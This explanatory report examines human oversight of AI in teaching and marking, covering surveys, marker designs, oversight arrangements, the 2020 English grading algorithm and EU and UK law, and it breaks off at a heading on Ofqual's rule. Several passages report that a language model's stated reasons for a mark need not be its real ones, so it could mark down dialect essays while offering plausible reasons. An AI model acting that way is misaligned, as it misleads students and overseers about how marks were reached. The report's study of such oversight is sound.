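# Human oversight of AI in teaching and assessment, and how to introduce it in stages

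## What AI does in teaching and marking, and what human oversight means

Schools, universities and exam bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare lessons, tutor students, comment on drafts and mark work. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct, override or stop such a system. Some arrangements put a human in the loop, so a person has to act on each AI output before it takes effect. Others are much looser, and in the loosest a department acts only if a student complains. Marking, or grading in American English, means judging student work and giving it a score or grade. An AI marker is a system that proposes or assigns those marks.

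How much checking a mark needs depends largely on what the mark is for. *Formative assessment* guides learning and leaves no lasting grade, as when a teacher writes two comments on a practice paragraph about Macbeth and hands it back. *Summative assessment* produces a grade that counts, such as an end-of-term chemistry test mark that goes on the school report. Assessment is *high-stakes* when the grade affects someone's qualifications, progression or admission, as with an A level on which a university place depends.

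The knowledge or skill that an assessment is meant to measure is called its *construct*. In a history essay, it might be the ability to weigh evidence about the causes of a war. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the intended interpretation and use of a mark. If long history essays score well whatever they argue, the mark partly measures length, and a teacher who treats it as a measure of historical reasoning is misreading it.

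### The uses, from worksheets to grades

Drafting lesson materials is the use of AI that affects students least directly. A teacher asks for a quiz, a worksheet or an easier version of a reading passage, and normally looks it over before the class sees it, so a mistake such as a wrong date in the quiz does harm only if the teacher misses it.

Tutoring removes that buffer. The system answers the student's questions directly, usually with no teacher present, so a mistake reaches the student at once, though it doesn't affect a grade. Tutoring also carries a less visible risk. In *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a Stanford overview, Barnard, Fesler and Loeb find that students often do better while they have AI help but then show no gain, or do worse, when they work alone.

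The next use is formative feedback, where the system comments on a draft and the student revises it. Barnard and colleagues report that AI feedback can lead students to revise more often, although human feedback is still better overall. A student can ignore a bad comment, but the students who most need feedback are often the least able to recognise one.

AI affects students directly when it marks their work. It can propose a mark for a teacher to confirm or change, or it can decide the mark, which then stands unless somebody objects. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published in January 2026 by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, describes automated essay scoring as well established in the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and the TOEFL, an English-language test. Ofqual does not allow an AI system to be the sole marker of the qualifications it regulates.

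An AI marker can also check human marks. It scores a script separately, and if its score differs widely from the examiner's, the script goes to a second person or the examiner gets more training. Unlike in the other uses of AI in marking, the AI's score doesn't have to count towards the student's result. Ofqual particularly supports work on this use.

### How many teachers mark with AI

Far fewer teachers grade with AI than prepare lessons with it. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a representative poll of 545 American schoolteachers in April and May, 62 per cent had used AI for their work. Of those users, 69 per cent had made quizzes, study guides or other materials with it and 52 per cent had planned lessons, but only 15 per cent, or about 9 per cent of all teachers, had graded or written feedback on student work. The survey combined grading and feedback in one question, so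 the share of teachers who grade with AI is at most 9 per cent and probably smaller.

British surveys give similar figures. Kenney's *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests* reports a June 2026 YouGov survey of 1,033 UK teachers. Eight in ten used AI, and 8 per cent of those users marked or graded with it. In the National Education Union's *State of education*, a February 2026 survey of 9,408 teacher members in English state schools, 7 per cent used AI for marking. Among secondary teachers, 10 per cent did, up from 6 per cent a year earlier.

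University staff, too, use AI more to prepare teaching than to judge students' work. In the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), 77 per cent of the teaching staff surveyed across 35 countries used AI in their teaching. The University of British Columbia (UBC) asked about feedback and grading separately in early 2026. Of 288 staff who used AI for teaching, 59 per cent used it to make course materials, 18 per cent to draft feedback and 7 per cent to grade.

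Two surveys point to higher figures, so it would be unwise to treat 7 or 8 per cent as exact. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports that 46 per cent of AI-using teachers in England used it for marking in late 2025, though this use was more limited in depth. The Statesboro Herald's *Survey finds mixed views on AI from Georgia teachers* reports that 62 per cent of teachers in a state audit had never used AI for grading, so a large minority may have at least tried it. These figures may include teachers who pasted in one essay out of curiosity, or who count polishing their own comments as marking.

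These surveys also don't show how much of the work teachers hand over. Gaines (2025), in *More college students are using AI for class*, reports on an analysis of 74,000 conversations from higher-education accounts by the AI company Anthropic. About 7 per cent concerned grading, and Anthropic's head of education research said that educators who grade with AI often automate much of the job. Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, found that 58 per cent of American public school teachers had no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback.

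### How an AI marker arrives at a mark

The simplest automated marker applies a fixed rule, such as giving one point for the answer "oxygen" and none for anything else. Essays and longer answers need more than a fixed rule, and three designs matter most. In a *feature-based engine*, designers choose measurable properties of a text, such as its length or how complex its vocabulary is, and a statistical model learns from human-marked scripts how to combine them to predict the mark a person would give. To make a *fine-tuned model*, developers take a large language model, which is a neural network that has already learned patterns from huge quantities of text, and train it further on marked scripts. It forms its own internal features, which may mean nothing to a human reader. With a *prompted general-purpose model*, the kind behind ordinary chatbots, someone supplies the mark scheme and the essay,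 perhaps with a few marked examples, and asks for a mark without training the model further.

The last design attracts schools and exam boards because one system can handle every question. That matters especially in England, where boards rarely reuse exam questions or try them out in advance, so they seldom have enough marked answers to train on. The drawback is a loss of control, as a comparison drawn from Williamson shows.

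| | Feature-based engine | Fine-tuned language model | Prompted general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an expert trace how the mark came about? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the mark rest on features relevant to the construct? | Designers control this | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation |
| Does the same script always get the same mark? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
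| Do the builders control the training data? | Fully | Only the marked scripts | No |
| Can it pick up bias from human marking? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it pick up bias from other training data? | No | Yes | Yes |

The "no" for human bias in the last column is presumably less certain once a teacher adds marked examples to the prompt. For all three designs, only a trial on the scripts in question can show whether the marks are reliable.

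A prompted model will readily give a paragraph of reasons for its mark, and the paragraph may read well (see the first row of the table). But Williamson cites research showing that the reasoning steps such systems report do not necessarily reflect the process that produced the answer. A teacher can test the stated reasons against the essay but cannot treat them as a record of how the system reached the mark. A language model can also give different outputs for identical input, even on settings that should minimise randomness, and providers sometimes update a model without announcing it (see the third row). A check in September may therefore be a poor guide to the system in use the following May.

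### How people go wrong when they check

*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong AI output, or letting AI do thinking that a person needs to do to learn or to judge. A pupil has over-relied on a chatbot if it solves all their homework equations and they then cannot start the first one in the test. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An example is a teacher who takes marks off an essay because AI feedback wrongly lists the conclusion as missing, even though it is on the page. *Anchoring* happens when a number someone has already seen pulls their later judgement towards it. For example, a teacher who would have given 12 out of 20 gives 15 after seeing the AI's mark of 16.

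Checking is also a different job from marking. Williamson warns that people may check work less well than they would have done it themselves, particularly when most of it is correct and the process lets them skip the thinking. An AI marker that is usually right creates these conditions.

### Degrees of oversight

A teacher's approval of an AI mark means little unless the teacher has read the script. If teachers read every script, however, the school saves little or no time, and the AI's mark may still anchor the teacher's. Williamson, drawing on legal research, says that when a person automatically approves an AI decision, the AI is still the decision-maker. By that test, if a lecturer clicks "approve" on 120 essays in ten minutes, the AI has decided the marks. One way to avoid anchoring is for the teacher and the AI to mark separately, with only the scripts on which they disagree then reviewed.

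Reviewing a sample takes much less work and catches problems that affect many scripts, but it often misses rare ones. Suppose two marks in a batch of 200 are badly wrong. A teacher who reads 20 scripts at random has about four chances in five of missing both. If the teacher does find a wrong mark and nobody can explain why the system gave it, it is hard to tell which other marks are reliable. Williamson leaves open whether people would then have to re-mark everything.

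Someone who monitors statistics watches averages, the spread of marks, and gaps between groups of students or between the AI and human markers, and need not read any scripts. This can expose patterns that no single script would reveal, such as the AI giving pupils who write in a second language lower marks than teachers give them for work of similar quality. It does little for a student whose essay the AI marked wrongly. Williamson asks how far such monitoring counts as human review, and regulators have not yet settled the question.

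Hearing appeals is the loosest arrangement, because a person reviews a mark only when a student objects. It depends on students noticing an error and being willing to contest it, and it will hardly ever catch a mark that is too high. People still debate whether a human should always review automated decisions or only when someone disputes one.

An institution can combine all four. A policy that only requires "a human in the loop" isn't useful, because it leaves out who the human is, what they see before they judge, how long they have, and whether they can change the result.

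### One essay, from draft to appeal

A first-year politics course at a British university might set a 1,500-word essay on compulsory voting. Before term, the lecturer chooses the AI tool, writes its instructions and mark scheme, and tries it on last year's essays. This is the first point where a person can step in, and a mistake here will recur in the marking of every essay.

In week five a student uploads a draft and gets an AI-generated comment advising her to cut her paragraph on Australia as off-topic. Australia has compulsory voting and the paragraph is her best evidence, but she cuts most of it. No mark is at stake, and no member of staff sees the comment unless the lecturer reads a sample of the feedback or gives students a way to query it. A student can also reject a bad comment herself if she knows the subject well enough to disagree, or if the lecturer has warned the class that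 the comments can be wrong.

She submits the final version in week eight. The essay is typed, so it goes straight to the AI marker. Software would first have to transcribe a handwritten exam, and Williamson notes that language models can "correct" what look like errors when they transcribe, so somebody would need to compare the transcript with the page. The AI marker proposes 58, two marks below the usual threshold of 60 for an upper second, and gives thin use of evidence as the reason.

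The lecturer reads the essay after seeing the 58 and gives it 59. She would have given it 64 on her own. If she had written down her own mark first, the six-point gap would have been clear, and the department could have sent the essay to a second reader. A moderator who samples the batch might pick this essay, but probably won't. The course leader, looking at the marks as a whole, might notice that essays built on foreign examples got unexpectedly low marks and ask why.

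If none of them catches it, the student can appeal. Whoever hears the appeal needs the essay and the mark scheme, and should ideally form a view before looking at either earlier mark. They also need a record of what the AI proposed, what the lecturer changed and when. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the lecturer arrived at the 59 by judging the essay or by adjusting the AI's proposed mark.

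## Reasons for keeping a human in charge of marks, and the objections

Records, second readers and appeals take up staff time, which is what most departments hope to save by using an AI marker. The saving could be large. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, estimates that a lecturer reads and writes a total of 85,000 words to mark one assignment, assuming 50 essays of 1,500 words, each read once and given 200 words of feedback. The reasons for keeping a person in charge of marks need to be good enough to justify this use of staff time.

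Six arguments come up most often. Some depend on AI markers making mistakes, so better software would weaken them. Others would hold even if the AI marker were perfect, though "perfect" needs defining. Williamson notes that an essay may have a range of legitimate marks, and that a "definitive" mark is just the one the most senior examiner chose. A perfect AI marker can therefore only be one that always gives the mark a panel of senior examiners would agree on if they had unlimited time.

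### Accountability: someone must answer for the mark

A grade can decide whether someone becomes a doctor. Somebody must answer for a decision like that, which means giving reasons for it, correcting it if it is wrong and accepting the consequences. Software can't accept consequences, so a person must be responsible for the grade.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a person must check every mark. An exam board could answer for the marks its AI system gave, just as a carmaker answers for brakes that a robot fitted.

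Putting a named person in charge of the AI marker can make accountability worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. One of its examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off backup pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe that helped start the accident.

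A lecturer who has to sign off 200 AI marks in an afternoon is in a similar position. If a student later proves that a mark was wrong, the record will show the lecturer's name, but probably not who bought the system or who decided that one minute per script was enough.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that most overseers can do the job. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined, seven called for "meaningful" human input, and none defined it. The evidence on how people perform is mostly discouraging. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but they tend to do so in ways that detain more defendants and widen racial gaps. But child-welfare staff in one Pennsylvania county did override many of an algorithm's errors.

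These findings may not carry over fully to marking, because a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas a teacher can check the AI's mark against the essay. Teachers may not have time to read the essay, however.

Green proposes moving the main responsibility from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it in writing, give evidence that the planned human check works, and win public approval. A university taking the same approach would have to show that its lecturers catch wrong AI marks before relying on them to do so.

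Even if an AI marker were perfectly accurate, somebody would still have to be accountable for the mark scheme and for the decision to use the system. But there would no longer be much of a case for having a lecturer approve each mark.

### Contestability: a student must be able to challenge the mark

A student who believes her mark is wrong should be able to find out why she got it and have somebody reconsider it. A language model cannot reliably explain how it reached a mark, so on this argument it shouldn't decide marks that matter. In *Ofqual boss*, Ofqual's chief regulator, Bauckham (2026), treats the ability to challenge a mark as a basic principle of public trust and says AI makes marks much harder to explain or scrutinise.

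A second examiner can review a mark by reading the essay afresh, whether a person or an AI marked it first. Explaining the mark is different because it depends on how the first marker works. The student needs an explanation if she wants to show that the reasoning was faulty, or to do better next time.

Human markers, however, may also struggle to explain their decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. People rely on hunches they can't put into words, misjudge their own motives and produce tidy reasons afterwards. A loan officer may favour an applicant for being well dressed, then cite the applicant's income. Yet nobody expects the officer to explain what happened in their brain. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions,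 but they think a few sentences about what mattered most, like those a person would ordinarily give, should often be enough.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces this reasoning to two premises in order to attack it. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that if they are, the worry that they ought to be more transparent is mistaken.

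People seem to overrate how well they understand each other. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think we ask more of algorithms because we wrongly believe we know how humans decide. Experts are also divided on whether explainability is an ethical requirement. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of 44 publications on medical decision-support systems, found 27 that did not consider it one and 17 that did.

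The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, whose critique Williamson summarises, objects that the double-standard argument is based only on individual minds. Courts have procedures designed to offset individual judges' failings, such as bias. Exam boards do something similar when they train examiners, standardise their marking and monitor the results. On this view, the fact that one examiner can't fully explain a mark doesn't justify leniency towards AI.

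Maclure is surely right that institutions matter, but an exam board could put an AI marker through many of the same procedures. The e-Assessment Association makes roughly this case in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*. It points out that double marking and moderation exist because human markers tire, drift and disagree. It cites a project in which AI matched moderated benchmark marks more than 91 per cent of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and passed answers to people when its confidence was low. The association exists to promote technology in assessment, so it probably chose a favourable example.

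Extra procedures don't so easily answer the argument in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023). Writing about medicine, Adams draws on *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) to argue that we can often find the reasons for a professional's decision in the norms of the profession, even when the professional can't state them. For example, an experienced history examiner who gives an essay 58 has absorbed shared ideas of what a good argument looks like, and a colleague can use the same ideas to work out what held the essay back. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, but nothing guarantees that its marks follow those norms. *Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, goes further and defends a double standard for AI and human decisions in some situations.

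A student may need only a good justification for a mark, not a true account of how the marker arrived at it. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* takes this position, on the ground that a human's real motives are hidden too. That seems right for a single appeal. If the AI's stated reasons fit the essay and the mark scheme, the student has about as much as a human marker would have given her. But a good justification for each mark isn't enough when the same fault affects many marks. Since a model's stated reasons need not be its real ones, it could mark down essays in an unfamiliar dialect and give a plausible reason every time.

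If the AI marker were perfectly accurate, reviews would never change a mark. But students would still want explanations to help them improve, and they would need a way to check whether the marker was as good as its owners claimed.

### Validity: an AI can agree with markers for the wrong reasons

An AI marker may agree closely with experienced examiners and still reward different things. A mark is valid only if it reflects the knowledge or skill being assessed, so agreement alone doesn't make the AI's marks valid. Someone who can judge that knowledge or skill directly should therefore stay in charge of marks.

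Williamson quotes assessment specialists who hold that automated systems typically evaluate only a small fraction of a construct such as writing, and that their marks can still correlate highly with human marks. This could happen if the students in a class who argue well also write more and spell better, because a system that measured only length and spelling could then put most of them in nearly the right order.

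Automated marking has trouble with unusual scripts, such as a brilliant argument by a student who spells badly, and with students who have learned what the system rewards. In one comparison that Williamson reports, automated markers built on BERT, an early language model from Google, gave undeservedly high marks to off-topic essays and to on-topic nonsense written in complex language.

Adams discusses a medical example of the same problem. A model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others with pneumonia. That was true of the data, but only because hospitals had given the patients with asthma especially aggressive treatment in intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home.

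Human marks can reflect the wrong things too. A teacher who marks her own pupils' coursework knows who works hard and who disrupts lessons, and this may affect the mark. It can't affect an AI marker that is given only the text, so the AI could be fairer to a pupil the teacher dislikes. This is an advantage in coursework, but it matters much less in external exams, where the examiner doesn't know the candidate. A school can also get part of the same benefit by hiding names.

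Hiding the name doesn't remove every clue about the writer either. Williamson describes a study in which Johnson and Zhang asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score essays without showing it any marked examples. The model predicted writers' ethnicity better than it predicted essay scores, and its marking differed between ethnic groups. Johnson and Zhang could not establish which aspects of the essays were responsible. Newer models may behave differently, but someone would have to check.

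Some researchers would relax the demand for validity. Williamson discusses a proposal by Ferrara and Qunbar to accept automated marks if a significant portion of the system's features are explainable and relevant to the construct, and if the marks are at least as accurate as human ones. The main attraction of this standard is that exam boards could meet it, but nobody has settled what counts as a "significant portion".

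This argument would fail if an AI marker gave the right mark on every script, including strange ones and ones students wrote to fool it, because it then wouldn't matter which features the marker used. Accuracy on last year's scripts is a much weaker achievement and doesn't refute the argument.

### Expertise: marking is how teachers learn standards

Teachers learn what a C or a first-class answer looks like partly by marking. If AI does the marking, the profession will gradually lose knowledge it needs for teaching and for checking AI.

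A paper presented at the 2026 conference of the Post Primary Teachers' Association, New Zealand's secondary teachers' union, urges the union to reject full automation of high-stakes marking and support a hybrid in which AI assists and teachers keep control. According to the Otago Daily Times, the paper says that teachers who mark external assessments consistently describe the work as valuable professional learning, and that for many teachers marking is how they "know" their students. New Zealand already marks some national tests automatically. Many union members think AI marking is inevitable, and some are "all for it" because it would save time, as long as a teacher remains responsible.

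A union has an interest in protecting its members' work, and teachers' accounts of what they learn from marking do not measure that learning. But Williamson, writing for a regulator, sees a similar risk in England, where practising teachers mark exams for part of the year and take what they learn back to the classroom. If exam boards stopped employing them, fewer people would be able to step in when a system failed shortly before results day.

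Teachers could get these benefits from marking even if their marks didn't count. A school could let AI set the grades and have teachers mark thirty scripts a term as training, then discuss where they differed. Williamson worries that schools would give this training low priority, or that it would lose its funding, once nobody needed the marks. Insisting on human marks may also be unfair if the AI is more accurate, because this year's students would get less accurate marks so that their teachers could learn. Some could miss a university place by one mark as a result.

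Perfect accuracy would make the loss of expertise more likely, since exam boards would have even less reason to pay teachers to mark. It also wouldn't settle who keeps the standard up to date. Williamson describes marking curriculum-based exams as an activity based on values, and notes that a system trained on past marks captures a particular moment. Examiners in 2040 may admire essays that examiners in 2026 would not, but someone will notice the change only if they have kept reading and arguing about student work.

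### Legitimate expectations, and England's 2020 algorithm

Students spend years preparing for exams on the understanding that trained examiners will judge their work. Bauckham counts this among their legitimate expectations and describes exams as an implied social contract, in which students submit to standardised tests on the promise that the results will have real value. Breaking that understanding wrongs the students and damages confidence in the grades, which are of little use if universities and employers stop believing in them. So an exam board shouldn't replace examiners with AI unless the public accepts the change.

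The nearest thing to a test of this argument came in England in 2020, when the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the COVID-19 pandemic. For each A-level subject, schools instead sent the exam boards a ranking of their students and the grade that teachers thought each student would most probably have got. Ofqual expected these grades to be too generous overall, so it used a statistical model to bring them into line with earlier years.

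In larger classes, the model used the teachers' ranking but not their grades. It started from the grades that the school's previous students had got in the subject, adjusted them for how well that year's group had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. In very small classes, where past results are a poor guide, students received the grades their teachers had given.

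If nobody at a school had got an A* in physics for years, and this year's group looked much like the previous ones, the model would probably produce no A* grades. Even the best physicist the school had ever taught might get only an A. A school could appeal if somebody had used the wrong data, but a student could not challenge her place in the ranking.

When the results came out in August, many students had lower grades than their teachers had submitted, and some lost university places. Private schools had more of the very small classes, so their students were more likely to keep generous teacher grades. Students protested in the streets, and Green quotes a chant that cursed the algorithm. Within a week the government and Ofqual dropped the model and gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade.

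The case fits the argument well in some ways. Ofqual had published its method, and a statistician could trace how it produced a grade, which no one can do with a language model. Ofqual still had to abandon it. Students expected a judgement of their own work and got an estimate that depended heavily on other people's work.

But the 2020 algorithm didn't use anything students had written, whereas an AI system that marked real exam scripts would at least base its marks on each student's work. The remedy also complicates the argument, because teachers' predictions largely ended the protests even though they weren't external marking by trained examiners either. Those predictions were also higher than the algorithm's grades. The anger may have been about algorithms, unfairness between schools, or simply losing grades, and we can't tell which from the events of 2020. Williamson treats both algorithms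 and teacher assessment as changes that can provoke strong reactions.

Expectations can also change, because they come from explicit promises and established practice. If an exam board announced AI marking before a course began and explained how it would work, it would break no promise to the students who then enrolled. The argument therefore supports long notice and public consent more than it supports a permanent ban.

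Within those limits, the argument holds even if AI marking is perfectly accurate. Bauckham says people would not trust even a "technically perfect" marking system if they did not understand how it worked or who was responsible when something went wrong. However, trust is separate from accuracy, and the public could just as easily come to trust a bad system.

### What students say about AI marking

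Not all students are hostile to AI grading. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with students on an introductory computing course at an American university. GPT-4 graded their short explanations of what a piece of code does. Before starting, 81 students read how the developers had tested the grader and how accurate it was, and took a short quiz on this. The other 74 learned only that an AI grader would be used. Afterwards, both groups rated statements on a scale from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree).

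| Statement | Average with explanation | Average without |
|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| I would like this grader's feedback when preparing for exams | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| I would like this grader to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| I would rather wait a week for human feedback | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Only the difference in perceived accuracy was statistically significant. The explanation made students think the grader was more accurate, but it didn't make them more willing to let it grade their exams, which both groups mildly favoured. In their comments, some students said that AI grading was fine for practice but that a person should verify marks that count.

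These students had volunteered for extra credit, and their course already used a simpler automated grader. Course staff validated its exam grades and heard appeals. Orgill and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why the students were so relaxed. If so, their answers support human oversight.

Other studies are less favourable. Orgill and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who used an AI grader wrote mathematical proofs that scored 11 per cent better, yet only about half said they were satisfied with the grader. They suggest that students may trust AI less with complex work. Copeland points to South African and South Korean research in which students often distrusted AI as a grader, but doesn't give the sample sizes.

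### Writing for a reader who understands

What students believe about a marker can change what they write. Orgill and colleagues cite earlier research in which students wrongly thought that an automated grader only looked for keywords, and often answered badly as a result. This gives some support to the last of the six arguments. People learn to write by addressing a reader who can follow them and might be persuaded. An AI marker is not such a reader, so students who write only for one will practise something other than communication, perhaps a bland or flowery style that happens to score well.

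Williamson takes the concern from Bennett and Zhang, who asked in 2015 how writing changes when the writer knows that the audience cannot really understand it. They had no answer, and Williamson says that finding one would require monitoring over time. At least one classroom writing tool, AcaWriter, has a notice telling students that it doesn't really understand their writing the way people do.

The claim that AI does not understand what it reads is weaker than it was in 2015. Williamson maintains that language models lack human understanding, and philosophers still argue about what understanding requires. But a current model can summarise a student's argument and identify the step that fails, which may be enough for many students to feel that someone or something is following them. Exams have also never been a good example of communication, because the examiner is a stranger who reads quickly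 and never replies, and students already write for the mark scheme.

Perfectly accurate AI marking would not prevent this harm, if there is one, because it happens before anybody marks the work. But the argument requires only a human reader, who need not be the marker. A teacher who reads a class essay and writes back about its ideas meets this requirement, even if the AI sets the mark.

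## Working out what the rules require

Rules on AI in education mostly depend on how a program is used rather than on the program itself. A school or university can have almost no duties when a program marks a practice quiz, but many when the same program marks a final exam. To work out its duties, the institution needs to know whether the result counts towards a grade, where the students are, who awards the qualification, and what a person does before the mark takes effect.

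### The EU AI Act and marks that count

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for systems it classes as *high-risk*, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Point 3 of the annex covers four uses in education: deciding who gets into an institution or course, evaluating learning outcomes (which includes AI marking), assessing what level of education somebody should receive, and watching for cheating during tests.

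Annex III adds that this includes evaluations that steer a student's learning, which on a plain reading would catch most adaptive tutoring software. The European Commission took a narrower view in the draft guidelines on classification that it published in May 2026. There it treats an evaluation system as high-risk only if the result feeds into a summative assessment, either as the final grade or as an intermediate grade that goes towards it. Software that tutors, gives feedback or adjusts the difficulty of exercises normally falls outside. These are some of the Commission's examples:

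| What the system does | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests, quizzes or exams that count | High-risk |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that a teacher later uses to set grades | High-risk |
| Recommends a course level for a new student | High-risk |
| Corrects a learner's pronunciation, for the learner's use only | Not high-risk |
| Checks submitted homework for plagiarism | Not high-risk |
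| Averages grades that students already have, using set weights | Exempt |
| Checks a teacher's draft exam for ambiguous wording | Exempt |
| Flags odd patterns in marks that teachers have already given | Exempt |

Schools should look most closely at the second row. The tool in that example supports everyday learning, but it is high-risk because its reports influence end-of-year grades. A school that starts using a practice tool's scores for final grades could therefore make an ordinary product high-risk. Under Article 25 of the Act, the school may then take on the legal duties of the company that made it. The same could happen to a university whose staff grade with a general-purpose chatbot that its maker did not intend for grading.

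The guidelines don't bind courts, and the Commission may change its examples. Anyone relying on an example should first check whether a final version has replaced the draft.

An AI marking system is still high-risk if a lecturer signs off each mark, so a university can't avoid the duties that way. The first row of the table covers systems that only propose grades. The Commission also classes systems that recommend a course level as high-risk. It accepts that staff make the final decision and can override the software, but a bad recommendation can still put a student at the wrong level.

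The way out is Article 6(3), which exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The system must also fit one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
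- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

No exemption applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them. The Commission expects education systems to do this often. An AI marker that judges how well a particular student reasons seems to profile that student, so its provider will probably struggle to use Article 6(3). The exempt grade calculator seems slightly inconsistent with this, since an average grade also evaluates a student. Presumably the calculator differs because it only does arithmetic on judgements that teachers have already made. A provider that claims an exemption has to document its reasons, and a school can ask to see them.

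### What the Act demands of a high-risk marker

The Act divides responsibilities between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

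Awareness of automation bias is a modest standard, because a lecturer can understand the bias and still approve a wrong mark. Article 14 doesn't set a figure for how many wrong marks an overseer should catch or require a person to read every script. Oversight has to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, which leaves room to argue about whether checking a sample would be enough.

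Article 26 covers the deployer, which will usually be the school, university or exam board. It has to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- give the oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the purpose
- monitor the system, and stop using it and tell the provider if it appears to put people's rights at risk
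- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them
- tell students that it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

Departments may overlook the word "authority". A teaching assistant who can query an AI mark but can't change it isn't an adequate overseer, however well trained.

Public institutions must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. Under Article 86, a student who is significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output, and who thinks it has harmed her rights, can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's part in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This explanation is closer to a short summary of the main factors than to an accurate record of how the model produced the mark.

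These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment passed that summer, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a machine, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

The duties will apply to AI markers already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new date. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing a marker's underlying language model looks like a significant change, though a provider might dispute that. Since providers update their models often, few AI markers are likely to stay outside the rules for long.

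The amendment also relaxed the Act's AI literacy duty. Organisations no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. This makes little difference to high-risk marking, because Article 26 separately requires trained overseers, but it somewhat reduces the burden on schools that use AI only for worksheets and practice.

Since February 2025, the EU has banned the use of AI to infer emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school therefore can't use an AI tutor that infers boredom from a pupil's face, even if the result doesn't affect the pupil's marks.

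### When a mark is an automated decision

EU data protection law already covers AI marking. In the 2017 Nowak case, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

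An organisation can still take such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Consent is a poor basis for marking, because a student who needs the grade can hardly refuse.

A mark that decides a university place surely affects a student significantly, unlike a practice score. It is less clear whether the mark for an essay worth 10 per cent of one module does.

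The meaning of "solely" is also open to argument. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require more than token human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, an AI marker's proposed mark might itself be an automated decision if lecturers nearly always adopt it, although a court might not extend a ruling about loans to exams.

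The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22 in the UK. An organisation may now automate most decisions that significantly affect a person, provided it tells them about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. These limits could apply to marking, because students sometimes write about their own illnesses.

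The 2025 Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament left "meaningful" mostly undefined, but an organisation deciding whether human involvement was meaningful has to consider how far it reached the decision through profiling.

Both the EU and the UK versions apply to decisions about individuals, which makes them hard to satisfy with less labour-intensive kinds of oversight. If a moderator reads 20 essays out of 200 and the AI's marks stand for the rest, the other 180 decisions still look solely automated. Monitoring average marks doesn't change that, and neither does an appeals procedure, which is one of the protections a student gets after an automated decision. A lecturer who reads the essay and is free to change the mark is meaningfully involved, but one who approves 120 essays in ten minutes almost certainly isn't.

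### Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker

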